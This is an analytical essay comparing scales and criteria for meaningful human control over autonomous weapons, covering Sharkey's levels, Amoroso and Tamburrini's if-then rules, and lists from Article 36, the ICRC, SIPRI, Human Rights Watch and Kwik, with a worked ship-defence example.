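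Shneiderman objects more broadly that scales of this kind put human control and automation at opposite ends of one line. He prefers two separate axes, since good design can increase both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the same framework to meaningful human control and identifies high autonomy with low human control as the combination to avoid.

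This complaint applies more to the 1978 scale than to Sharkey's, which grades only the selection of targets and the decision to attack. A missile that steers itself for a thousand miles can still be at level 1 if a person chose what it would hit. But Sharkey's scale doesn't account for software that helps people to judge. A program that warned an officer about a hospital beside the target would add automation and improve control, yet the level would stay the same. Shneiderman's chart, however, has no units on its control axis, so an assessor would need something like Sharkey's conditions to place a weapon on it.

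Shneiderman also gives a reason to treat defensive weapons differently, because they, like airbags and pacemakers, have to act before a person could intervene. He asks that such systems have extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. The comparison is limited because a defensive weapon, unlike an airbag, may have to identify whose aircraft is approaching.

### When the level changes during a mission

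A weapon need not stay at one level. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, points out that human involvement can change during an operation, which makes rigid classifications less useful. The American CODE project, for instance, aims to let one person supervise a group of drones, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the form of this control can vary with operating conditions.

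Some years earlier, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended abandoning efforts to define levels of autonomy. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called such levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development, in a passage that Shneiderman quotes. The board proposed looking instead at how responsibility moves between people and machines during a mission, an approach that Autonomy COI (2015), a Pentagon research group, later summarised.

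The board was advising people who develop and buy autonomous systems, and its objection has less force against someone judging a single attack. Suppose a drone sends pictures to an operator and waits for approval, but is programmed to attack by itself if it loses the radio link. Its strikes are at level 3 while the link holds and at level 5 afterwards. Grading each strike is easy, but it is harder to give the drone a single grade. A cautious grader would choose the level with the least human control at which the drone can attack. Its designers could improve that grade by making it fly home when the link fails.

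A weapon can be at two levels at once if it attacks what the US directive calls "specific target groups". For example, a commander may choose a tank platoon and leave the weapon to select which tanks to hit.

### When people use a high level badly

Sharkey's ranking assumes that the division of work largely determines how well people think. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, are less sure. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested a range of levels, partly because intermediate ones might keep operators involved and aware. Kaber has since suggested that models based on such levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in a reply, describing a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what people observe in practice.

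People made the decision to fire in one of the worst failures of a weapons interface, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. According to Cummings, investigators found nothing wrong with the software or hardware. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so during a battle they had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the rate in their heads or on scratch pads.

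Judged only by how the crew and the machine divided the work, the attack belongs at or near level 1. But it fails Sharkey's conditions badly, because the crew misunderstood the situation and had little time to discover their mistake. They also made this mistake while gathering and analysing information, and the five levels do not grade those stages.

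## Matching the level to the mission: Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules

A naval gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts people in a town both fail on Sharkey's scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, keep the five levels but drop the search for one acceptable level for all weapons. They propose rules that set the level of control each use requires. Where states have not agreed on a rule, the two strictest levels apply.

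### Why no single level works

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, compared three policies that treat all weapons alike. Under "boxed autonomy", people set the target type, area and time limit, then do not intervene. This can work when a commander already knows what the target is and where it is, but not when a munition searches for hours and the commander's information goes out of date.

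"Denied autonomy" never lets a machine select and attack a target, so it would outlaw missile defences that few people object to. "Supervised autonomy" keeps a human on the loop who can override the machine. That suits missile defence, but it would also let armies build ever faster attack weapons that their supervisors cannot follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite research in which automation bias was worse when a person could only override the machine.

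The American delegation in Geneva had also said in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. A government can use this argument to avoid any firm requirement. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent that by fixing what human control must achieve in every case, even though the level of control varies.

### Three jobs for the person in control

Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three roles, each addressing one of the main worries about autonomous weapons: unlawful attacks, gaps in responsibility and loss of dignity.

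As a *fail-safe actor*, a person has to stop a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that a machine could outperform soldiers on average and still make some disastrous mistakes. Better software makes these examples less convincing, but the inference holds as long as people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. To act as a fail-safe, operators need training in how the weapon fails, information they can understand, and the time and means to intervene.

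As an *accountability attractor*, a person has to be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon's use violates the law. The person does most of this job before the attack. The commander must understand the weapon and the surroundings well enough to predict the result with confidence. Otherwise, the commander can later plead that nobody could have foreseen it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the suggestion that the state could simply pay for all civilian damage, regardless of fault, because compensation repairs a loss without condemning and punishing a crime.

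As a *moral agency enactor*, a person has to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy combatants. The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that a robot attacking a combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that deciding to kill someone involves more than checking that they are a lawful target. The operator therefore has to decide on the attack, not merely be present while the machine carries it out.

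Human control must do all three jobs every time. A veto can fail to do so, since an attack may go ahead while the supervisor is still undecided. This helps explain why Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto alone only for weapons that fire at objects.

### Two altered levels

Sharkey's level 4 gives a person "restricted time to veto" an attack. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, a human supervises the weapon and "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack", with no time limit mentioned. Their level 4 therefore covers an operator who has ten minutes as well as one who has ten seconds. This makes the level easier to accept in some cases, but it leaves out what matters most to the operator, which is how much time there is to intervene. A rule that permits level 4 should specify that time.

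Sharkey's level 5 describes an attack "without human involvement". Amoroso and Tamburrini change this to "without *further* human involvement" and add that the program follows mission goals that people set when planning or activating it. Their wording is more accurate, since someone always launches the weapon, and it matches what they call boxed autonomy. The change does not make level 5 acceptable to them.

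### How a rule works

Each rule has an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part describes the use:

| Question | Facts that matter |
|---|---|
| What is the mission? | Defence or attack; targets that people identified in advance or that the weapon finds on the way; people and occupied objects, or unoccupied ones |
| Where will it happen? | Civilians, civilian objects and friendly forces nearby; hostile autonomous systems; how fast the surroundings change |
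| How does the weapon work? | Its sensors and data processing; whether it learns, operates in a swarm or loiters |

The "then" part names the required level. By default this is level 1, where a person selects the target, or level 2, where a person chooses among targets that a program suggests. Anything looser needs a specific exception that states have agreed on. The 2021 paper suggests what those exceptions might allow:

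- Level 4 may be acceptable for weapons that only defend, and only against objects.
- Level 3, where a person approves the program's choice, may be enough for targets that people selected during planning. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed that could make the attack unlawful.
- Level 3 may also be enough against people or occupied objects in "fully structured" surroundings, such as high seas or deserts without civilians. The operator can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. The authors' example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun for the border with North Korea.
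- Level 5 is unacceptable unless the area and time are so narrow that the targeting decisions are reliably traceable to people.

Loitering, learning and swarming all count in favour of levels 1 and 2, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

Sharkey rejects level 3 outright. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that it encourages automation bias, but allow it where people have already made the main decision. Their 2020 article adds a practical reason for allowing it: a weak communications link may carry too little data for an operator to choose targets, but enough to approve or reject them.

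Two missile examples show where Amoroso and Tamburrini draw the line on level 5. They count a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks as level 1, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person chose that line of tanks. A British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator, who must believe there are targets in the box but does not choose which to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this. They point out that an earlier Brimstone with only this autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that a person could guide by laser.

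The list allows level 3 for a sentry gun that finds people in an empty desert but does not mention a weapon that finds uncrewed radars there. Read literally, the default would therefore require stricter control over attacks on the radars than over attacks on the people. The 2020 version avoids this by allowing level 3 for any target found in fully structured surroundings.

### A ship under missile attack

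Suppose a warship is alone on the open ocean and its captain expects a missile attack. The ship has an automatic gun like the Phalanx. One of the authors' sample rules fits this case: if a weapon only defends against objects, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, then an operator must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. An assessor would apply the rule in this order:

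1. **What:** The gun only defends the ship. Its target profile covers incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard.
2. **Where:** There are no civilian or friendly ships or aircraft within range, and the crew can see any that approach on radar.
3. **How:** The gun repeats a few fixed actions. It stays on the ship, does not loiter and does not learn during use.
4. **Level:** Both conditions hold, so the rule requires level 4. An operator must watch the gun throughout and be able to stop it.

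Level 3 would be dangerous here because an operator would have to approve each shot. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. If four arrive together, the operator would have two and a half seconds per missile.

The arrangement must still provide moral agency, accountability and a fail-safe. Moral agency is the easiest, since the gun destroys only missiles. The captain can answer for turning on the automatic mode after checking the sea and sky. The fail-safe is much harder. In a 2019 footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded that some defensive functions may be too fast for a person to follow. They suggested a display that colours incoming objects by their similarity to known projectiles. That might help an operator notice an aircraft a minute away, but hardly one that the gun is about to shoot, so level 4 is close to level 5 during the last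 ten seconds. Most of the fail-safe work therefore has to happen earlier, by keeping friendly aircraft away and turning the gun off when others approach.

Amoroso (2025) defends this result on legal grounds in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law*. The law requires only feasible precautions, so people need not examine each target when doing so would put lives at unacceptable risk.

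A change in the facts can raise the required level:

| Change | Required level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners and fishing boats come within range | 1 or 2 | The surroundings are no longer structured |
| The crew add crewed aircraft to the target profile, with no civilians in the area | 3 | The gun can now kill people, but the surroundings are still structured |
| The crew add crewed aircraft, with airliners nearby | 1 or 2 | No exception applies |
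| Drones that learn and circle for hours replace the gun | Probably 1 or 2 | The weapon is less predictable |

If the operator leaves the console, the gun drops to level 5, and the crew must turn off its automatic mode.

The first change is the most troublesome. Nobody can deliberate over each missile in ten seconds, so requiring level 1 or 2 near a busy coast effectively forbids the automatic mode, even though missiles may still attack there. A sensible rule would let the crew keep level 4 if they narrowed the target profile to speeds and flight paths that no airliner could match. But states would have to negotiate this additional exception, and navies would certainly want it.

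### Who would agree the rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to write the rules into a treaty, possibly a new protocol to the CCW. A state that wanted an exception would notify the others, set it out as an if-then rule and justify it. Their 2019 version also suggests, following an earlier proposal, that states might have to keep a record of each engagement. A treaty body could ask for these records if there was enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation. A check like this is necessary because the difference between level 3 and level 4 may be a single software setting that no outsider can see.

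Amoroso and Tamburrini require consensus on exceptions, which puts the burden on whoever wants less human control. If talks fail, levels 1 and 2 remain in force. But this default applies only once a treaty exists, and a government that relies on missile defence has good reason to block the treaty until it has its exceptions in writing. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped the prospect of exceptions would soften such opposition, but there is little sign of this so far. Amoroso counted the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and India among 12 states openly opposed to a treaty in 2025, and the 2026 review conference produced no negotiating mandate.

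A government could adopt similar rules on its own. The US directive of 2012 let supervised weapons defend crewed sites and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. That is close to an if-then rule, but senior officials could waive it. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) discuss the related case of software that advises on targets. They treat national doctrine as second best there, but hope it might help lead to a treaty later.

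### How many rules

The "if" part could generate a huge number of cases. Even if each of the three questions involved only three yes-or-no facts, there would be 512 combinations. Most would need no rule of their own, because states have to write one only where they want an exception to the default. A few broad classes, such as ship defence and sentry guns, might be enough.

The 2019 text is stricter, however, and asks for exceptions that fit "specific types and models" of weapon. A state could not then use an exception for one model to cover a very different weapon, but states would have to reopen talks whenever a software update changed how the weapon behaved. It would be more practical to write exceptions for classes of weapon and require states to report important changes.

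Commanders would still have to make hard judgements under fewer rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not define "sufficiently structured" surroundings, and a stretch of sea can fill with fishing boats in an afternoon. The rule should therefore specify who checks the facts, how often, and what the crew must do when the facts change.

### Is the strict default justified?

The case for the default is that mistakes about control may get people killed, so humans should keep the decision until states agree that looser control is safe. The default also covers weapons that nobody has thought of yet, because under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules a new kind of weapon starts at level 1 or 2. The ICRC's 2021 proposal, by contrast, would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

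Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon by setting limits beforehand, just as someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature without watching the heating. In Wood's military example, an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out.

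Amoroso and Tamburrini also accept level 5 within narrow enough limits, so they and Wood mainly disagree about how narrow those limits must be and who sets them. Wood leaves that to users and explicitly assumes that they act in good faith. A treaty can't safely rest on that assumption, and even conscientious officers may misjudge where farmers will be at night. The default is therefore reasonable for weapons that could kill people. It is harder to defend for an attack on an uncrewed radar in an empty desert, where there is nobody to harm and a strict rule may expose a pilot to more danger.

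The default also assumes that levels 1 and 2 give people real control. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press reports that Israeli forces used software to list bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was male. If the officers only approved the software's choices, this was level 3. But an officer who picked from the list at the same speed would be at level 2 and no better as a fail-safe. The rules therefore need to set conditions like Sharkey's as well as a level.

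### Would exceptions for defence spread?

In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini were willing to consider level 4 for all weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", which could have included a gun guarding a base against intruders. This was the most dangerous loophole in their rules, because almost any army can describe its weapons as defensive. By 2020 they had closed it by limiting the exception to weapons that fire at objects.

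Pressure on the exception will probably continue. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, protects a tank even while the tank is attacking. The 2020 article would allow it at level 4, except where there are many civilians. But crews may need it most when fighting in a city, and they are unlikely to turn it off. Because the exception is limited to objects, it will also cover more targets as armies replace crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones, and a weapon that attacks a robot in a street can still kill the people beside it. States could limit this by allowing each exception only for a narrow target profile and in surroundings without civilians, but some vehicles and ships would then be harder to defend.

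## Grading by criteria: lists from campaigners, the Red Cross and researchers

Sharkey's scale puts a hasty choice from a computer's list of targets at the same level as a careful one. A list of criteria can separate the two, because the assessor checks what the operator knew and had time to consider, as well as who chose the target. Most of the published lists require a predictable weapon and an operator who understands it. They differ on whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon after launch, whether it matters what the weapon attacks, and whether accountability is part of control or a result of it.

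### Four elements of control

In 2013 Article 36 required adequate information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. By April 2016 Article 36 had added conditions for the weapon itself. The revised list has four elements:

1. "Predictable, reliable and transparent technology". People can expect the weapon to respond in certain ways. It is not prone to failure, it fails safely when it does fail, and its ordinary users can understand how it works.
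2. Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the weapon and the context of use. This includes which objects match the target profile, whether or not the commander wants to hit them, and how widely the warhead spreads its blast and fragments.
3. "Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention". Someone decides to activate the weapon while the information is still fresh. If the weapon will operate for a long time, someone may also need to be able to stop it.
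4. "Accountability to a certain standard". This covers the commander, and also the wider system that produces the weapon, maintains it and supplies the information.

All four are matters of degree. Article 36 treats them as adding up to an overall amount of control and also requires enough of each, but does not say how much is enough. Its example is a weapon that attacks the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. That might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about what else is in the area. Neither the list nor existing law specifies the point at which the commander can no longer make a reasonable legal judgement.

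Roff and Moyes, whose work underlies the list, defined some of its terms more precisely. A transparent weapon lets its operator find out what goals it was pursuing and why it acted as it did. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the context and the harm the weapon might do. No person can act within a picosecond, but Roff and Moyes accepted intervention by "another system, process, or human". An automatic cut-off could therefore count as the potential for intervention, which makes this element easier to satisfy than its wording suggests. An assessor should record who or what would intervene.

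### Questions for weapon reviews

Article 36 takes its name from the article of the 1977 treaty that requires states to review new weapons. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the group turned its elements into questions for these reviews. Shortened, they are:

- **Technology:** Are the parts that identify, select and attack targets predictable, reliable and transparent enough? Can reviewers see how the weapon sorts objects into targets and non-targets?
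- **Target profile:** Is it specific enough? Which military objects match it, and which other objects or people do?
- **Area and time:** Can the commander limit both tightly enough to judge the strikes the weapon might make? Could circumstances change so that a strike becomes illegal or pointless?
- **Physical effects:** Are they appropriate, given the uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike?
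- **Intervention:** How long can the weapon operate, and how many times can it attack? What does it report back? Can the commander switch it off or change its settings?
- **Accountability:** Do the procedures allow for command responsibility, and does someone also answer for the weapon's technical performance?

Reviewers could use test results to answer the questions about the technology and the target profile, provided the tests included tractors, ambulances and people as well as tanks. The settings and operating instructions would show the limits on area and time. Reviewers would need a demonstration at full range, with someone jamming the radio, to find out whether an abort command gets through. For accountability, they would want to see which posts carry responsibility and what records the weapon keeps.

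Article 36 sets no minimum standard here either, and it expects the answers to affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. For example, a munition that attacks any large vehicle might need to be confined to a fenced-off valley and limited to ten minutes, while one that recognises only a single type of military radar could safely operate for longer.

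The answers can also go out of date, so Article 36 wants a new review whenever a software or configuration change affects human control. If an air force lets a separate computer send firing instructions to a drone that a person used to control directly, reviewers should examine the whole arrangement again, even though the aircraft is the same.

These are good questions, but governments would be answering them about their own weapons. The same answers could lead a cautious government to reject a weapon and a less cautious one to buy it. Article 36 thinks national reviews are not enough by themselves and wants a treaty that obliges states to ensure human control. Such a treaty would require reviewers to ask about control, but they would still have to decide how much is sufficient.

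### A standard drawn from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from what armed forces already do. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist, and Paul Scharre was working at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They compared soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft and ground targets, ships launching missiles beyond visual range, and automatic defences like the Phalanx, which at least 30 countries had. They concluded that meaningful human control has three essential components:

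1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not meet this standard. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see can meet it, because the pilot knows the weapon and the general situation, even though they depend entirely on sensors and computers to find the target. No one has to know everything. A pilot may rely on the staff who chose a target, and each person is responsible for their own part.

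Training records and realistic tests would show whether the requirements for design and training are met. Horowitz and Scharre point to the US directive, which requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, protection against tampering, and tests against an enemy who adapts. To check whether the decision was informed, an assessor could ask the operator to explain why the attack was lawful and see whether the explanation includes anything that was not on the screen. "Enough" information and "effective" control are again matters of degree, even though the components look like pass-or-fail conditions.

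The authors started with existing weapons because they thought states were unlikely to adopt a definition that ruled out weapons they use without controversy. They also argued that a standard that a bow and arrow fails cannot identify what is new about autonomy. That is a strong argument against very demanding lists. But a standard based on current practice will approve nearly all of it, so it can hardly reveal that armed forces already have too little control over some of their weapons. A year later, Roff and Moyes wrote that how far current practice should shape expectations was still open to negotiation.

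### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, concentrate on what the users of a weapon can restrict. The two organisations held a workshop in Stockholm in 2019 at which experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The report recommends combining three types of control:

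- **Controls on the weapon's parameters of use** restrict its targets, its tasks, its area and duration of operation, and its effects. They also include fail-safes, for example a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy itself if it leaves its area.
- **Controls on the environment** keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates. Navies can declare exclusion zones for ships, and armies can put up barriers and warning signs.
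- **Controls through human-machine interaction** let the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

These measures serve a requirement that the user both have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the particular surroundings and exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. An assessor therefore cannot simply count the measures. A fence around a valley, for example, helps the user to be certain of the effects, but someone still has to judge whether the attack is lawful.

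Many of these measures are easy to check. An inspector can read the time limit in the weapon's settings, walk along the fence, and measure the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response, which Boulanin and colleagues put at anything from milliseconds to minutes. Reasonable certainty is much harder to show. If a weapon goes through 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong object, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, and only in conditions like those of the trials. The report gives no percentage for "reasonable", so the assessor would have to decide whether 1 per cent is low enough.

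Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) covers much of the same ground in its proposals for a treaty. It explains components that first appeared in November 2019 in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had prepared. There are three groups:

- **Decision-making components:** the operator understands the surroundings and how the weapon works, including what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
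- **Technological components:** these can include the weapon's predictability and reliability, its ability to send relevant information to the operator, and a person's ability to intervene after activation.
- **Operational components:** these limit when and where the weapon operates and what it can target. The limits could apply to the time between the legal assessment and the strike, the duration, the size and nature of the area, and the types of target.

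Human Rights Watch says that each component promotes control but that none is sufficient alone. The words "can include" leave open which of the technological components a weapon must have. This suits a proposal for negotiations but makes the list hard to use as a checklist. The most useful item for an assessor is probably the time between the legal assessment and the strike. Records can show this interval to the minute, and it directly measures how old the commander's judgement was when the weapon fired.

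### Conditions for designers

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) derive their tracking and tracing conditions from the philosophy of free will. They build on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has prior causes. Roughly, Fischer and Ravizza hold people responsible for actions that come from their own way of making decisions, provided it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines.

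The tracking and tracing conditions apply to the whole system of people and machines, not just to a person in the loop. Tracking requires the system to respond to human moral reasons and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Tracing requires that the outcome can always be followed back to at least one person who designed or operated the system.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both conditions necessary. In practice, tracking comes in degrees, since a weapon may respond to some reasons and not others. An assessor could test it with pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. A weapon that attacks a soldier who is aiming a rifle should hold fire when the same soldier raises both hands, because that change is morally relevant. If only the weather changes, its choice of target should stay the same. To test tracing, the assessor could ask the responsible designer or commander to predict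 the results beforehand.

Further work has tried to make the conditions usable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to turn tracking into design requirements, using the example of cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, set out to remove an ambiguity in the idea so that designers could apply it more easily. Weapons also raise the question of whose reasons should prevail. A designer may want the weapon to hold fire when it is uncertain, while a commander whose troops are under attack may want it to shoot. Both have moral reasons, and the weapon cannot respond fully to both.

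### A synthesis of the literature

By 2022 there were dozens of such lists. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, argued that they look more different than they are because each presents its criteria in isolation. To find what they had in common, Kwik collected statements that governments, international organisations, campaigners and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021. Kwik included any statement that claimed or implied that a condition was necessary for meaningful human control or contributed to it, and gave all statements equal weight regardless of who made them.

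Kwik first sorted the statements into the six categories of an earlier survey, Musco Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), then merged and divided these until five remained. Kwik also searched for phrases such as "is a function of" and "would require", which connect one condition to another. These connections put the five elements in an order that follows the steps of military targeting:

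1. **Awareness:** the commander understands the weapon, the surroundings, and how the weapon will react to them and to enemy countermeasures.
2. **Weaponeering:** this is the military term for matching a weapon to a target. The commander decides whether to use the autonomous weapon at all.
3. **Context control:** the commander restricts the weapon's settings, its area and its time of operation, and may keep a live link to it.
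4. **Predictability:** awareness and context control together allow the commander to foresee the likely effects.
5. **Accountability:** if something goes wrong, the earlier steps show who knew what and who decided.

The order shows an assessor where to look for the cause of a failure. In Wood's anti-tank example, a commander who was unaware of the weapon's weakness would not think of keeping it away from farmland. Kwik retells a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that appeared to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had actually learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones. Its users would have known its accuracy in tests but still lacked awareness.

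Weaponeering gets little attention in the other lists, which mostly cover how to control a weapon that someone has already decided to use. Kwik calls it the ultimate form of human control, since a commander with doubts can choose a different weapon. Records of refusals would be good evidence that commanders exercise this control. If they have used a weapon hundreds of times and never turned it down, the decision may have become a formality.

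Giving every statement equal weight is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it does not show how much support each idea has among governments. The sources are also not independent, because many draw on the same few papers by Article 36, Roff and Moyes. Even complete agreement among them would not show that the conditions produce control in practice. A reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* thought the paper excellent but suggested that it might underestimate the "black box" problem, which is that people often cannot tell how an AI system reaches its results.

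### The lists compared

| Criterion | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Human Rights Watch | Boulanin and colleagues | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable weapon | Yes; also reliable and transparent | Through design and testing | Must respond to moral reasons and facts | Possible technological component | Needed for reasonable certainty | Result of awareness and context control |
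| User's knowledge | Outcome sought, weapon and context | Enough to ensure lawfulness | At least one person in the chain | Weapon and surroundings, with time to deliberate | Enough for reasonable certainty | Weapon, surroundings and how they interact |
| Limits on area and time | More of either means less control | Not a component | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, within context control |
| Target type | Only how specific the profile is | Not a component | Not listed | Yes, plus a separate ban | Yes | Commander may restrict it |
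| Stopping the weapon after launch | May be necessary for longer operation | Not required | Not required | Possible technological component | Where necessary | Disputed |
| Accountability | Separate element | Result of control | Within tracing | Result of control | Purpose of human judgement | Result of control |
| Matter of degree | Yes | Pass or fail, but with elastic words | Stated as necessary conditions | Yes | Yes | Partly |

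### Stopping a weapon after launch

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that Sharkey co-founded, took the strictest position. Its 2014 minimum standards included a means of rapidly aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it, and that only modern, advanced weapons let commanders redirect a projectile in flight. Whole classes of weapons that armies have used since ancient times would therefore fail the group's standard.

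This is a good reason not to require an abort function on every weapon, but the comparison with a stone leaves out time. The thrower has picked the target, and the stone lands within seconds. An artillery shell may take a minute. A munition that searches for nine hours is beyond its commander's control for all that time, and it selects the target itself. Horowitz and Scharre rely on trained operators knowing how the weapon will behave, but operators can know this without knowing who will enter the search area hours after launch.

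The law also provides some support for being able to intervene. Article 36 infers from the duty to call off some attacks that it should be possible to do so, but the group says only that intervention "may be necessary" when a weapon operates for longer. Kwik found that a live link was the only element that some sources actively opposed as a strict requirement. Others insisted that people must take part in decisions in real time, and Kwik left the dispute open.

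The conditional position is the most convincing. An assessor can estimate how long the commander's information will stay accurate and compare this with how long the weapon will operate. The information may last for hours over open sea with no ships nearby, but only a few minutes beside a busy road. A weapon that stays active for longer than the information lasts needs either a shorter timer or someone who can stop it. A live link counts only if that person has the information and time to use it. Boulanin and colleagues warn that people find it hard to concentrate on supervision for long periods and generally perform better in an active role.

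### Whether the target matters

Target type appears in the lists for two reasons, only one of which is about control. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the legal protection of people and of objects such as trucks can change quickly, so a commander who uses a weapon against them can be less certain that its strikes will be lawful than one who uses it against tanks. This makes target type a sensible criterion, though an assessor could also include it under predictability.

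The other reason is ethical. Human Rights Watch proposes banning weapons that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound, because it believes killing people on this basis violates their dignity. The ICRC has also proposed banning the targeting of people with autonomous weapons. This objection would remain even if control were excellent, for example if a commander were certain that a sentry gun would shoot anyone who entered a closed strip of land, had chosen that result deliberately, and could switch the gun off at any moment.

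It is clearer to keep the ethical objection separate from the other criteria, as Human Rights Watch does by proposing a distinct prohibition on the weapons that raise it. If the objection were one item on a list, a high mark for reliability might seem to make up for it, though opponents of these weapons believe nothing could. Keeping it separate also lets people who reject the objection use the rest of the list.

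### Whether accountability is part of control

Kwik gives the fullest argument for treating accountability as a result. Holding someone responsible generally requires showing what they knew or intended and that they caused the harm. Awareness and predictability provide evidence of what the commander knew, while weaponeering and context control show what the commander did. Someone who understood a weapon and still sent it into an unsuitable area cannot plead ignorance or blame the weapon because it made the final selection.

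Human Rights Watch finds the same order in international criminal law, where a court must establish that a commander had "effective command and control" over subordinates before it can hold the commander liable for their crimes.

But good control does not lead to accountability as naturally as Kwik suggests, because investigators also need records and access to witnesses, and courts need jurisdiction. An army could give its commanders excellent information and then delete the logs. Article 36 addresses this gap by requiring structures of accountability that extend beyond the commander. If a careful commander's weapon does something unforeseeable, Kwik's steps would probably show that the commander did nothing wrong, which a victim's family may not regard as accountability.

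One risk of making accountability a separate criterion is that a government could declare commanders responsible for everything their weapons do and consider the criterion met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without real control may be unfair, and that such responsibility is hard to enforce in court. An assessor grading a single strike should therefore give no credit for such a declaration. For a weapon or an armed force, it makes sense to check separately whether records, investigators and procedures exist.

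### When one criterion makes up for another

An assessor also needs to know whether a weapon can pass despite a low mark on one criterion. Horowitz and Scharre call all their components essential, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both of theirs necessary, so under either list a weapon that fails one criterion fails overall. Other lists are more flexible. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) treats control as a matter of degree that may vary with the context and with the competence of the people and machines available.

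Kwik accepts that strict limits can compensate for a poor understanding of the weapon. A commander who cannot follow how an advanced AI system selects its targets might use it only over an empty stretch of ocean. But elsewhere Kwik and a co-author argue that a commander who understands a weapon too little cannot use it lawfully at all. These positions are compatible if limits can compensate only up to a point. A commander who uses the weapon only over empty ocean can do without knowing why it selects one warship over another, but still needs some idea of whether it will stay in the area.

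Averaging scores across criteria would hide a failure on any one of them. If an assessor marked each of Article 36's four elements out of ten, a weapon with full marks for technology, information and accountability but zero for human judgement would average 7.5, even though nobody had decided on the attack. A safer method is to set a minimum score for each criterion and allow trade-offs only above it, such as accepting a broader target profile in exchange for a smaller area.

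## Setting the minimum: where control becomes meaningful

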